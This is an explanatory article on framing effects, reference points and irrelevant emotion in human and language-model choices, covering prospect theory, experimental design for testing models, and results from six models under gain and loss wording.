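# How wording and irrelevant emotion affect the choices of language models

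## What are framing effects, reference points and irrelevant emotion?

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same options and outcomes in different words. Psychologists and economists have studied framing effects in people for more than forty years. Researchers now look for them in large language models too, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people ask these models for advice on money and health and let them make some decisions on their own. Researchers also test whether an irrelevant sad or angry passage changes a model's decision. Many of the test problems and most of the vocabulary come from the older work on people.

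The best known of those problems comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia imagined an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programs against it. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the programs described in terms of deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D offered a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose C and 78% chose D.

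Both groups faced the same two programs. If 200 of 600 people live, 400 die, so A and C are the same program described in two ways, as are B and D. All four options also have the same expected value (the average payoff of an option, with each outcome weighted by its probability) of 200 survivors. Neither the sure program nor the gamble is a mistaken choice. But the majority choice differed between the groups even though the outcomes were the same, and that difference needs explaining.

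Researchers often measure such a shift as a framing gap, which is the share choosing the safe option under gain wording (what is kept or saved) minus the share choosing it under loss wording. Here the gap is 72 minus 22, or 50 percentage points. Different students read the two versions, so the experiment did not directly show any individual switching. But if the two groups were alike, 72% of students would pick the sure program under gain wording and 78% would pick the gamble under loss wording, so at least 50% would do both.

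A framing effect can change how many people choose an option without changing which option most people choose. In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) gave 170 people online a version of the problem with 720 lives at risk. Most chose the sure option under both wordings, but the share was 16 points higher under gain wording (71%) than under loss wording (55%).

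The principle at stake is invariance, which Tversky and Kahneman defined in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) as the requirement that "different representations of the same choice problem should yield the same preference." In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a chooser assigns a utility to every outcome and takes the option with the highest average utility. The theory allows people to be cautious or bold, but not to prefer A to B and also D to C, because that would mean ranking the same two options in opposite orders. Theorists had already given up other axioms to bring the theory closer to what people do, but Tversky and Kahneman considered invariance too basic to give up.

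The harm from inconsistent choices is hard to identify in the disease problem but clear in another problem from the 1981 paper. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 students two decisions to make together. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students, 73%, took the sure gain and the gamble on the loss. Combined, these picks give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite picks, which only 3% made, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When 86 respondents were shown the combined amounts, all of them chose the better option.

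The two disease versions are arguably not equivalent, because they differ in what they mention as well as in tone. "200 people will be saved" omits what happens to the other 400, and "400 people will die" omits the 200. The experiments in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested this by pairing nine gain descriptions with nine loss descriptions, 81 combinations in all, in samples of 906 and 521 people. Which outcomes the descriptions mentioned, good or bad, explained much of the variation in people's willingness to take risks, but a considerable framing effect remained. A test that reuses the 1981 wording on a language model therefore mixes the effect of framing with the effect of which outcomes are mentioned.

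### Gains, losses and the reference point

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed a theory of how people actually choose. The theory starts from a reference point, which is the level from which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. In expected utility theory, a $20 bet on a coin toss is a choice between one's present wealth and an even chance of ending up $20 above or below it. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) considered this psychologically unrealistic for small sums, because people think about winning or losing $20 and hardly think about their total wealth.

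Wording can move the reference point. Readers told how many people a program "saves" may start from 600 deaths and count survivors as gains, while readers told how many "die" may start from 600 people alive and count deaths as losses. Earlier losses can also affect the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman describe a bettor who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. If the bettor counts from the present, the bet could win $140 or lose $10. If the bettor counts from the start of the day, the possible results are breaking even or finishing $150 down. Prospect theory implies that a person who counts from the start of the day will be more willing to bet.

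The second ingredient is a value function, v, which turns gains and losses into subjective value. It flattens with distance from the reference point in both directions: the step from $10 to $20 feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. It is also steeper for losses, a property that goes by the name of loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) put numbers on the curve. They had 25 graduate students make long series of choices between gambles and sure sums, worked out from these each gamble's certainty equivalent (the sure amount that a person finds as good as the gamble), and fitted a formula to every student separately. With the median values the function is:

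v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses.

To score a gamble in the simplest way, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. An outcome at the reference point is worth zero and drops out. For the disease problem this gives:

| Option | Calculation | Score | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: save 200 for sure | 200^0.88 | 105.9 | 72% |
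| B: one-third chance of saving 600 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 | 92.8 | 28% |
| C: lose 400 for sure | −2.25 × 400^0.88 | −438.5 | 22% |
| D: two-thirds chance of losing 600 | 2/3 × −2.25 × 600^0.88 | −417.7 | 78% |

A beats B, and D beats C because it is less bad. The preference reverses, as it did among the students.

The reversal comes from the curvature of the value function, not from loss aversion. Saving a third of the people has about 38% of the value of saving everyone, which is more than the value of a one-third chance of saving everyone. Losing two-thirds of them is about 70% as bad as losing everyone, which is worse than a two-thirds chance of losing everyone. With an exponent of 1 instead of 0.88, both pairs would tie. The loss-aversion factor of 2.25 multiplies both C and D, so it cannot change which scores higher. Without it, the sure loss still scores worse, at −194.9 against −185.6.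 Loss aversion matters when a single gamble mixes gains and losses, as in the $20 coin toss, where the possible loss outweighs the equal gain and most people decline.

The calculation leaves out one part of the theory. Prospect theory replaces probabilities with decision weights, because people tend to overweight small chances and underweight moderate and large ones. With the median weights from 1992, a one-third chance of a gain counts as about 0.34, which changes almost nothing, while a two-thirds chance of a loss counts as only about 0.56. D then scores about −353 and C about −439, so the gamble's advantage under loss wording becomes much larger. All these figures are only illustrative when applied to human lives, because they come from choices about sums of up to $400. The formula also only ranks options, so it cannot predict whether 72% or 95% of people will choose one, and some people's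 choices do not fit the curve at all.

Two problems in the 1979 paper shift the reference point by telling people they have just received money. In the first, people have received 1,000 and choose between another 500 for sure and an even chance of another 1,000 or nothing. Most take the sure 500. In the second, they have received 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing, and most gamble. Yet in both problems the sure option leaves them 1,500 richer than at the start, and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal chance. The same formula gives the same pattern, valuing the sure gain at 237 and the gamble at 218 in the first problem, and the sure loss at −534 and the gamble at −491 in the second. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) have since given both problems to language models in *Behavioral Economics of AI*.

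### Rewording, reflection and the kinds of framing

The two problems in that pair are equivalent only because of their starting sums, which are easy to overlook. Without them, a sure gain of 500 leaves a person 1,000 better off than a sure loss of 500. Turning gains into losses of the same size is called reflection. Someone who plays safe with gains and gambles with losses after a reflection is not being inconsistent, because the outcomes have changed. The switch conflicts with expected utility theory only when the second problem also starts with an extra 1,000, which makes the final outcomes the same.

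Still, I think the money problems differ in more than wording, because receiving 2,000 and handing back 500 is a different series of events from receiving 1,000 and then 500 more.

The two versions of the disease problem describe the same events, so only the wording differs. A language model that avoids risk when it could win money and takes risks when it could lose money shows the reflection effect. Because winning and losing are different outcomes, that result doesn't show whether wording alone would change the model's choices.

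Prospect theory allows that people can be cautious about likely gains but take risks for unlikely ones. In the 1992 data, the students chose the risky option in 10% of choices about gains with a probability of one-half or more, and in 78% of choices about gains with a probability of one-tenth or less. For losses the pattern reversed, with 87% choosing risk at high probabilities and 20% at low ones. People should therefore respond differently to a test that uses long shots than to one that uses even chances.

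The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which wording can affect a choice between a safer and a riskier option. *All Frames Are Not Created Equal* (Levin, Schneider and Gaeth, 1998) distinguishes this from attribute framing, in which the wording of a single property can affect how favorably people judge the thing described. For example, a patient may think better of an operation described as having 98% survival than of the same operation described as having 2% mortality. The calculation above does not apply to attribute framing, because there is no choice between a gamble and a sure thing. A common explanation is that a favorable label brings favorable associations to mind. The paper also describes goal framing, which concerns how persuasive a message is when it presents, for instance, the benefits of acting or the harms of not acting.

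In a study by McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky, described in the 1986 paper, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of 100 surgery patients, 90 survived the operation and its aftermath, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. Of 100 radiation patients, all survived the treatment, 77 were alive after a year and 22 after five years. Of the people who read these figures as survival rates, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those who read them as death rates. Cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to zero apparently impresses people more than raising immediate survival from 90% to 100%. Experienced physicians shifted as much as clinic patients did.

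Tversky and Kahneman name two ways a decision maker could avoid framing effects. One is to translate every version into a standard form before judging it, for example by restating all death rates as survival rates. The other is to value outcomes and probabilities in strict proportion, as someone who goes by expected value alone does. People do neither spontaneously. A language model that writes "200 saved means 400 dead" before it answers has taken the first step of a translation, but experiments are needed to test whether its answer follows from that step.

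### Emotion about the choice and emotion from elsewhere

Feelings can influence a decision whether they come from the thing under consideration (integral affect) or from something else (incidental affect). *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a charity worker who shows a photograph of a starving seven-year-old girl to someone walking in a park on a sunny day. The walker's distress at the photograph is integral affect, and the good mood from the sunshine is incidental affect. Both may influence the donation, even though the good mood has nothing to do with the child.

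The distinction between relevant and irrelevant emotion also applies to more serious decisions. *The role of emotions in cancer patients' decision-making* describes a patient who is afraid because of a diagnosis and still angry after an argument with a spouse. The fear concerns the illness, and a doctor who ignored it would probably advise the patient badly. The anger has no bearing on which treatment is better, but it can affect how the patient perceives the risks.

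One explanation is that people judge an option by how they feel about it and mistake a leftover mood for that feeling. Västfjäll and colleagues describe supporting experiments in which the effect of mood vanished once people noticed the mood's real source, such as rainy weather. People who try to correct for a mood can also overshoot. Fear and anger are both unpleasant but alter judgments of risk differently, so sorting feelings into good and bad is not enough to predict their effects.

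Researchers can run the comparable test on language models without settling whether the models feel anything. They control the text or images in the prompt and observe the choice. Emotional context is irrelevant if it carries no information about which choice is correct or best, and this depends on the task. A customer's account of a death in the family is irrelevant to a refund rule based only on the date of purchase. But if the rule has an exception for hardship, the same account could determine the correct decision, and the model should consider it.

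Framing and emotion overlap somewhat, because a word like "die" is itself upsetting. Wall and colleagues asked people to list their thoughts before choosing. People wrote more positively about the sure option relative to the gamble under gain wording than under loss wording, and this difference in tone predicted their choices. But tone added no predictive power once the researchers accounted for which option people had argued for earlier and more often. Moods reported on a standard questionnaire varied with the wording but did not predict choices. This kind of emotion comes from how the options are described, so it belongs with framing. An experiment on irrelevant emotion keeps that description the same and adds emotional material around it.

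### Why one prompt can yield different answers

Each participant in the disease experiment answered once, but a language model can answer the same prompt a thousand times, and its answers may differ. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far. The software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them and adds it to the text. This procedure, called sampling, repeats until the answer is complete.

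A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model draws each token. The probability of a token with score z is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the answer is a single token, A or B, and the score for A is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 the model answers A in about 73% of runs, and at 0.5 in about 88%. As the temperature approaches zero, it answers A practically every time. A reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem before answering, may draw thousands of tokens before it chooses, and an early token can change the direction of the reasoning.

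A model's response to a prompt is a set of probabilities, and any single answer is one draw from it. If a model picks A in 60% of runs, two runs of an identical prompt will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this noise but distorts the results in another way, at least when the answer is a single token. A drop in the underlying probability of A from 90% to 60% doesn't change the answer, while a drop from 51% to 49% looks like a complete reversal.

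## How can one tell whether wording or emotion changed a model's choice?

A language model's answers to two prompts can differ because the wording changed, because something else in the prompt changed with it, or because the software randomly sampled different tokens. A controlled experiment separates these causes. In an invented example, a museum basement holding 300 paintings is flooding. One plan will certainly save 100 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 300 and a two-thirds chance of saving none.

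### Changing the wording and nothing else

The experimenter first lists the outcomes and probabilities of each plan, then writes every version from that list. Under gain wording, the sure plan reads "100 paintings will be saved and 200 will not be saved." Under loss wording, it reads "200 paintings will be lost and 100 will not be lost." Both sentences account for all 300 paintings, which avoids the mismatch in the 1981 disease problem. The introduction, question and answer format are the same in every version.

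A test of wording has to present each topic in both the gain frame and the loss frame. Suppose a model takes the safe option 80% of the time for paintings and 50% of the time for fruit trees, whatever the wording. If the test worded the paintings only as gains and the trees only as losses, it would show a gap of 30 percentage points, all of it due to the topics. With both topics in both frames, the model would take the safe option 65% of the time under each wording. For this reason, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) pairs each of its four scenarios with a mirrored version in the opposite frame.

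The order of the options also matters, because a model may favor the option listed first or labeled A. If the safe plan comes first under gain wording and second under loss wording, that preference will look like a framing effect. Experimenters can randomize the order on every run or use both orders for every prompt, as *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did by swapping the labels. Keeping a single order throughout would also avoid creating a false gap, but it could push the answers so far toward one option that a real gap would hardly show.

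Each prompt then needs many runs, each in a new conversation so that the model doesn't see its earlier answers. Thirty runs give only a rough estimate. If the model picks the safe plan in 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated to contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments) extends about 18 percentage points either way. With 300 runs, it extends about 5.5 points.

More runs do not make up for too few scenarios, though, because even a thousand answers about four scenarios reveal little about how a model would respond to others. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by recalculating their results 5,000 times from random draws of scenarios, keeping all the answers to each scenario together. The resulting intervals reflect how much the findings depend on which scenarios were in the test.

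Finally, a test needs paraphrases, which keep the facts and the frame but use different sentences. They can reveal a gap that depends on one particular phrase, and they measure how much a model's choices change when only the wording changes.

### Neutral and positive controls for emotion

A good test of irrelevant emotion compares a prompt containing an emotional passage with a neutral control, which has an unemotional passage of similar length in the same place. A control with no added passage would not be enough, because any extra text lengthens the prompt and may distract the model. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) kept the two passages within 10% of each other in length.

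In one test case, a lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. The prompt also includes either a vivid account of the applicant's hardship or a passage about something unrelated, such as a botanical garden. A model that follows the rule will refuse with either passage.

A model that refuses every applicant will give the same answer with or without an emotional appeal, just as a model that sets emotion aside will. To tell the two apart, the experiment needs a positive control, a version in which a relevant fact changes and the decision should change with it. Chun and Elkins raised the credit score to 700, which calls for approval. If a model still refuses, its consistent answers in the other versions are not evidence that it can set emotion aside. A framing test can include a similar check in which the sure plan saves 290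 of the 300 paintings instead of 100. A model that weighs the outcomes should nearly always choose that plan.

It is hard to write a neutral passage that differs from the emotional one only in emotion. In one of Chun and Elkins's pairs, the applicant in the neutral passage wants a decision strictly by the rules, while the applicant in the emotional passage pleads for an exception, so the request differs too. A neutral passage about a botanical garden differs from a hardship story in topic as well. A closer control would report the same hardship in flat language so that only the tone varied, though it could not measure the effect of the sad events themselves.

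Independent readers should also rate how moving the passages are. Chun and Elkins did not include this step. If nobody finds a story moving, we learn little about the effect of emotion when the story doesn't change a model's choice.

### Four measures of change

The table gives the usual measures with invented results.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing gap | Safe share under gain wording minus safe share under loss wording | 70% − 40% = 30 points |
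| Average shift | Approval rate with the emotional passage minus approval rate with the neutral control | 50% − 50% = 0 points |
| Flip rate | Matched pairs with different decisions, divided by all pairs | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂), in radians | For 70% and 40%: 1.98 − 1.37 = 0.61 |

The average shift and the flip rate in the table come from the same 100 pairs. When the emotional passage is included, ten decisions change from refusal to approval and ten change from approval to refusal. These changes cancel out, so the approval rate stays at 50% even though 20 applicants get a different decision.

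Changes often cancel out in this way when two sets of answers are nearly alike. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 math problems. Their accuracy differed by only 0.58 points, yet 9.1% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were the reverse.

Flip rates also depend on which answers the experimenter allows. Zhang and colleagues let models reply "uncertain" as well as "yes" or "no," and counted any change of category separately from a direct reversal between "yes" and "no." A single combined rate would count a move from "yes" to "uncertain" the same as a move from "yes" to "no."

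Cohen's h measures the difference between two percentages on a scale where the same gap gives a larger value near 0% or 100%. A 30-point gap gives an h of 0.61 between 40% and 70%, but 0.82 between 65% and 95%. The original disease problem, with 72% and 22%, gives about 1.05. The statistician Jacob Cohen suggested reading 0.2 as a small difference, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, but he advised against using these labels where a field has better guidance. Since h uses only the two overall percentages, flips in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in the average shift.

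### Flips that would have happened anyway

A flip rate means little unless one knows how often the model's answers differ when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model approves the same case in 70% of runs with an emotional passage and 40% of runs with a neutral control. An answer from an emotional run will differ from an answer from a neutral run 54% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). But two emotional runs will differ 42% of the time and two neutral runs 48% of the time, an average of 45%. Changing the passage therefore adds only 9 percentage points to the disagreement.

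For any independent runs, the excess disagreement is (p₁ − p₂)², where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates for a case. Here it is 0.3² = 0.09, or 9 points. The 30-point shift looks larger when reported as a raw flip rate of 54% and smaller when reported as the excess. Because squares are never negative, a rise in one case and a fall in another both add to the excess. An experiment that reports both the average shift and the excess can detect an overall shift in one direction as well as effects that run in opposite directions.

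The simplest baseline comes from running the same prompts again. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reran identical prompts with eight trials for each comparison. For one model, DeepSeek V3.2, the average choice rates on triage questions moved by about 1.4 points between the two rounds, and the more frequent answer changed in 4.3% of comparisons.

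Other baselines control for other sources of disagreement. Hwang and colleagues compared how often a model's choice flipped between frames with how often it flipped between plain paraphrases, which controls for the model's general sensitivity to wording. This is especially useful at a temperature of zero, where repeated runs mostly agree. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which studies how models respond when users disagree with them, replayed the same conversation without the user's objection. If a model changes its answer about as often in the replay, the objection had little to do with the change.

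### Showing that an effect is small

In the 100 matched pairs above, the average shift was exactly zero, but the sample is small. When the shift is zero, its standard error (the typical sampling error) is the square root of the flip rate divided by the number of pairs, √(0.20/100), or 4.5 points. The 95% interval runs from about −9 to +9 points, so the emotional passages might raise or lower approvals by several points.

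A conventional significance test would show no significant difference here. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can mean either that there is no meaningful difference or that the data are too few or too variable to reveal one. An equivalence test can show that an effect is probably too small to matter, though no experiment can show that it is exactly zero.

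The researcher first chooses a margin, say 5 points in either direction. Two one-sided tests follow. One tries to reject the possibility that the true shift is 5 points or more upward, and the other the possibility that it is 5 points or more downward. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher concludes that the shift lies within the margin. The same decision follows from checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. (The interval is 90% because each of the two tests leaves out 5% at one end.)

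For the 100 pairs, the 90% interval runs from −7.4 to +7.4 points. It extends past a margin of 5, so the test is inconclusive. With 1,000 independent pairs and the same flip rate, the interval would shrink to between −2.3 and +2.3 points. The average shift would then count as equivalent to zero, even though 20% of individual decisions would still flip.

Lakens (2017) points out in *Equivalence Tests* that a test for a difference and a test for equivalence can give any combination of results. The table shows how to interpret some invented results using an equivalence margin of 5 points. It uses 95% intervals for both tests, which makes equivalence slightly harder to establish.

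| Average shift (95% interval) | Is there a difference? | Is it smaller than 5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (−2 to +2) | None detected | Yes |
| +2 (+1 to +3) | Yes | Yes |
| +6 (+2 to +10) | Yes | Unresolved |
| +12 (+8 to +16) | Yes | No |
| 0 (−9 to +9) | None detected | Unresolved |

The result in the second row is common in tests of language models, where thousands of runs are easy to do and make tiny effects detectable. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed detectably between the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, well inside the preset margin of 10.

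An estimate inside the margin doesn't rule out a larger effect if its interval extends past the margin. Chun and Elkins use a margin of 3 points and describe a shift of 2.4 points as within it, but the 95% interval runs from −1.1 to +5.8. By the rule above, that result is inconclusive, since the emotional passage may have had no effect or one larger than 3 points.

The margin is a judgment about consequences, so researchers should justify it and fix it before seeing the results. Chun and Elkins based theirs on tolerances in lending, emergency triage and grading. Chandramouli and Gernand recorded a margin of 10 points after a first study of 360 runs and before the 11,160 runs that followed. A finding of equivalence within 10 points would not be enough for a lender who cares about a difference of 3. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids picking a margin by reporting the smallest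 one the data support. For the 100 pairs, that would be 7.4 points.

Narrower margins require more pairs. Lakens's formula, adapted to matched pairs, requires about 8.56 × flip rate ÷ margin² pairs for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence when the true shift is zero. At a flip rate of 20%, that means 686 pairs for a margin of 5 percentage points and 1,904 for a margin of 3. Singh's version uses 6.18 instead of 8.56, which is too low for this purpose and gives only about a 60% chance.

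### Threats to validity

Even a precise result can mislead if the model has seen the test problem before. The disease problem has appeared in papers and textbooks for decades, so it is very likely in the training data of current models. A model might reproduce the published human pattern, or it might recognize the puzzle and point out that the options are the same. Neither response shows how it would handle an unfamiliar choice. Changing the names does little to prevent recognition, because the flooded museum problem has the same pair of plans and the same thirds. A better test would also change the probabilities and the structure. For rule-based decisions, Chun and Elkins tried unusual cutoffs that a model is unlikely to have memorized, such as a credit score of 723.

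Emotional text often contains relevant evidence. A story of hardship may suggest that an applicant will struggle to repay a loan, so a model that becomes more cautious after reading it may be reasoning well. Emotional details are more likely to be relevant when the rules allow exceptions. Experimenters can check for this by having people who know the rules decide each case with and without the emotional passage, then dropping any case where the correct decision changes. If no rule settles the choice, experimenters have to argue that the passage is irrelevant, and readers may disagree.

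Rewordings meant to be equivalent may also differ in content. Anyone can check that a 60% chance of success is a 40% chance of failure, and in Zhang and colleagues' test two people also reviewed each scenario for other differences. Stories are harder to check. One rewording by Hwang and colleagues turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate." They treat the facts as unchanged, but a reader could reasonably think the second post is less harmful, so a model that changes its decision may be responding to a change in content.

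An effect is hard to see when a model already picks one option almost every time. Suppose a model's score for option A exceeds its score for B by 5, so that at a temperature of 1 it picks A in 99.3% of runs. If new wording cuts the lead by 1, the share falls only to 98.2%. If the lead starts at 0.5, the same cut lowers the share from 62% to 38%. A small gap on a lopsided question may therefore be due more to the question than to the model's insensitivity to wording. For choices between a gamble and a sure amount, researchers can adjust the sure amount until the model chooses each option about half the time, or compare certainty equivalents between frames. For decisions under a rule, they can use borderline cases, although the correct answer may then be open to dispute.

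The answer format also limits the conclusions. A model that has to reply with a single letter cannot work through the problem in writing, call the options equal or ask for more information. Its choice may differ from the advice it would give in a normal conversation. Free-text answers avoid this but need a rule for extracting the decision, and that rule can greatly affect the results. In a small side study, Singh changed only the filter that extracted a model's final answers to math problems, and the measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output.

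Unusable answers can also distort a comparison. If a model approves 50 of 100 cases and ten of its refusals are garbled, the approval rate among the remaining answers is 56%. If refusals are garbled more often with the emotional passage than with the neutral control, the emotional passage will appear to raise the approval rate even when the model's choices are the same.

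## Do models choose differently when outcomes are worded as gains or as losses?

Many chat models choose the safe option far more often when a prompt describes outcomes as gains than when it describes the same outcomes as losses. It is less certain whether reasoning models do too, because the claim that they don't rests mainly on an experiment that changed the outcomes as well as the wording.

Early studies found that models chose differently depending on the wording. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) tested GPT-3 on the disease problem at about its original odds. GPT-3 took the gamble in 11.3% of runs when the options were about saving people and in 60.0% when they were about people dying. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) found that GPT-3.5 also switched programs between the two wordings. *Do Large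 Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (Suri, Slater and colleagues, 2023) found attribute framing in GPT-3.5, which rated an item as more effective when the prompt described its features positively. But *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) warned that such problems were probably in GPT-3's training data and that small changes to them could alter its answers.

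### Six models that answer directly

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand collected 11,519 choices from six models, all of which had to answer without reasoning first. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash had a thinking step, and they turned it off.

The four scenarios put at risk 600 people in an outbreak, $600,000 in a reserve fund, 600 pieces of town equipment in a storm, and 600 hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option saves a third for certain, and the gamble saves all or nothing. In the outbreak and the storm, the gamble has a one-in-three chance of success, so both options have the same expected value. In the other two scenarios, the prompt gives the chance of success only as a range from 10% to 50%.

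Each scenario in the main comparison has a gain version and a loss version, and each version was run 30 times. The first three columns of numbers show the results when the models read only the scenario. The last three show the framing gap when the models could also read two, three or four "information cards" about the options.

| Model | Safe, gain wording | Safe, loss wording | Gap, no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
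|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, every model gambled much more often under loss wording than under gain wording, as people tend to do. All six mostly played safe under gain wording, so the size of the gap depended mainly on how often they gambled under loss wording. There, Llama 4 Maverick almost always gambled, while Gemini 2.5 Flash played safe in 70% of runs.

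The mirrored versions show that the topics did not cause the gap. In the original set, the outbreak and the fund are worded as gains and the storm and the wildfire as losses, and the mirrored set reverses this. Every model had a gap of at least 23 points in each set.

The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the frame the same. Across the three versions, the gap without cards varied by 7 points for the most consistent model and by 50 for the least consistent. In the outbreak scenario, the safe option is "200 people are saved for certain" in one frame and "400 people will die for certain" in the other. As in the 1981 disease problem, the two sentences mention different outcomes, and this difference may account for part of the gap.

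### What changed when the models could read more

The cards test whether a model depends less on the wording when it knows more about the options. Each scenario comes with seven cards, under titles such as Benefits, Worst case and Reliability, and each card gives one line about each option. The model first saw only the names of the cards and listed the ones it wanted, then read those cards and chose an option. The models nearly always took as many cards as they could, and they favored Worst case and Reliability.

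With two cards, the gap was smaller in all six models. From two cards to four, it shrank further in GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 235B and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini, whose gap was then larger than without any cards. Of the 18 gaps measured with cards, only those for GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 235B with two had 95% intervals entirely inside the study's 10-point margin.

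Two features of the experiment make it hard to conclude that information usually protects a model from framing. The first is the format of the prompt. A model without cards answered right after reading the scenario, while a model with cards had a task to do first and chose in a second turn. Some of the fall between zero and two cards may come from this change in format, which does not affect the comparison between two cards and four.

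The second is the content of the cards, most of which counts against the gamble. In the outbreak, for example, the gamble takes effect two weeks late and has unknown side effects, while the safe program works immediately and has mild, well-documented ones. Only the Benefits card gives a reason to gamble. A model that reads such cards has a good reason to choose the safe option under either wording. But under gain wording the models already chose it nearly every time, so the cards could raise the safe share only under loss wording. That would shrink the gap between the two wordings even if the wording mattered as much as before.

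The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this explanation closely. Without cards, it chose the safe option in 97% of runs under gain wording and 70% under loss wording. Suppose the cards' only effect is to raise the score of the safe answer, relative to the gamble, by 1.6 under both wordings. At a temperature of 1, the shares would become about 99% and 92%, and the gap would fall from 27 points to 7. With four cards, the actual shares were 98% and 92%. This calculation is rough because the shares are averages over different scenarios. But Chandramouli and Gernand also ran a regression that estimates the effect of loss wording on the log-odds of a safe choice, which, unlike percentages, don't compress effects near 100%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the estimate was −2.1 both without cards and with four.

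The slant of the cards cannot explain why GPT-4o-mini shifted in the opposite direction. Under loss wording, it chose the safe option in 60% of runs with two cards and in 34% with four, so it gambled more when given more arguments against gambling. Chandramouli and Gernand offer no explanation. The cards also restate the outcomes, often in the opposite frame. The Benefits card describes what each option saves, and the Worst case card describes what it fails to save. A fair test would need cards that favor neither option, and a condition in which the cards only repeat the outcomes.

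For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak scenario when it was described in terms of deaths. With cards, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of runs on that version and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96% on every other version. Without the outbreak, GPT-4.1's gap with cards was at most 1 point and GPT-4o's at most 3. The models may have been repeating the well-known answers to the disease problem, or the word "die" may itself have affected their choices. In either case, testing these two models on the outbreak alone would have greatly overestimated the effect of wording in the other three scenarios.

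### Why a model that calculates would ignore the frame

A model that picks the option with the higher expected value should make the same choice under either wording. In a new version of the flooded museum example, the gamble has an even chance of saving all 300 paintings or none. Under gain wording, the sure plan saves 100 paintings and the gamble saves 150 on average. Under loss wording, the sure plan loses 200 and the gamble loses 150 on average, so the gamble is better by 50 paintings in both cases.

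Switching from gain to loss wording doesn't change the difference in expected value between any two options. If an option saves x out of N things, gain wording counts x and loss wording counts x − N, so the switch changes the option's expected value from E[x] to E[x] − N. Both options are reduced by the same N. This doesn't hold for prospect theory's curved value function v, because v(x − N) is not v(x) minus a constant.

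When two options have equal expected values, however, comparing those values cannot settle the choice in either frame. The disease problem is a tie of this kind, as are Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak and storm problems. A model could do the arithmetic perfectly and still show a framing effect on all of them if wording influences how it breaks ties.

Some models appear to calculate expected values and use a rule to break ties. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found that nine models mostly chose the option with the higher expected value, and preferred the sure option when the expected values were equal. A model that always broke ties this way would make the same choice whether outcomes were worded as gains or as losses. The nine models also showed little loss aversion. They weighted losses an estimated 0.88 to 1.59 times as heavily as gains, compared with Tversky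 and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 for people.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

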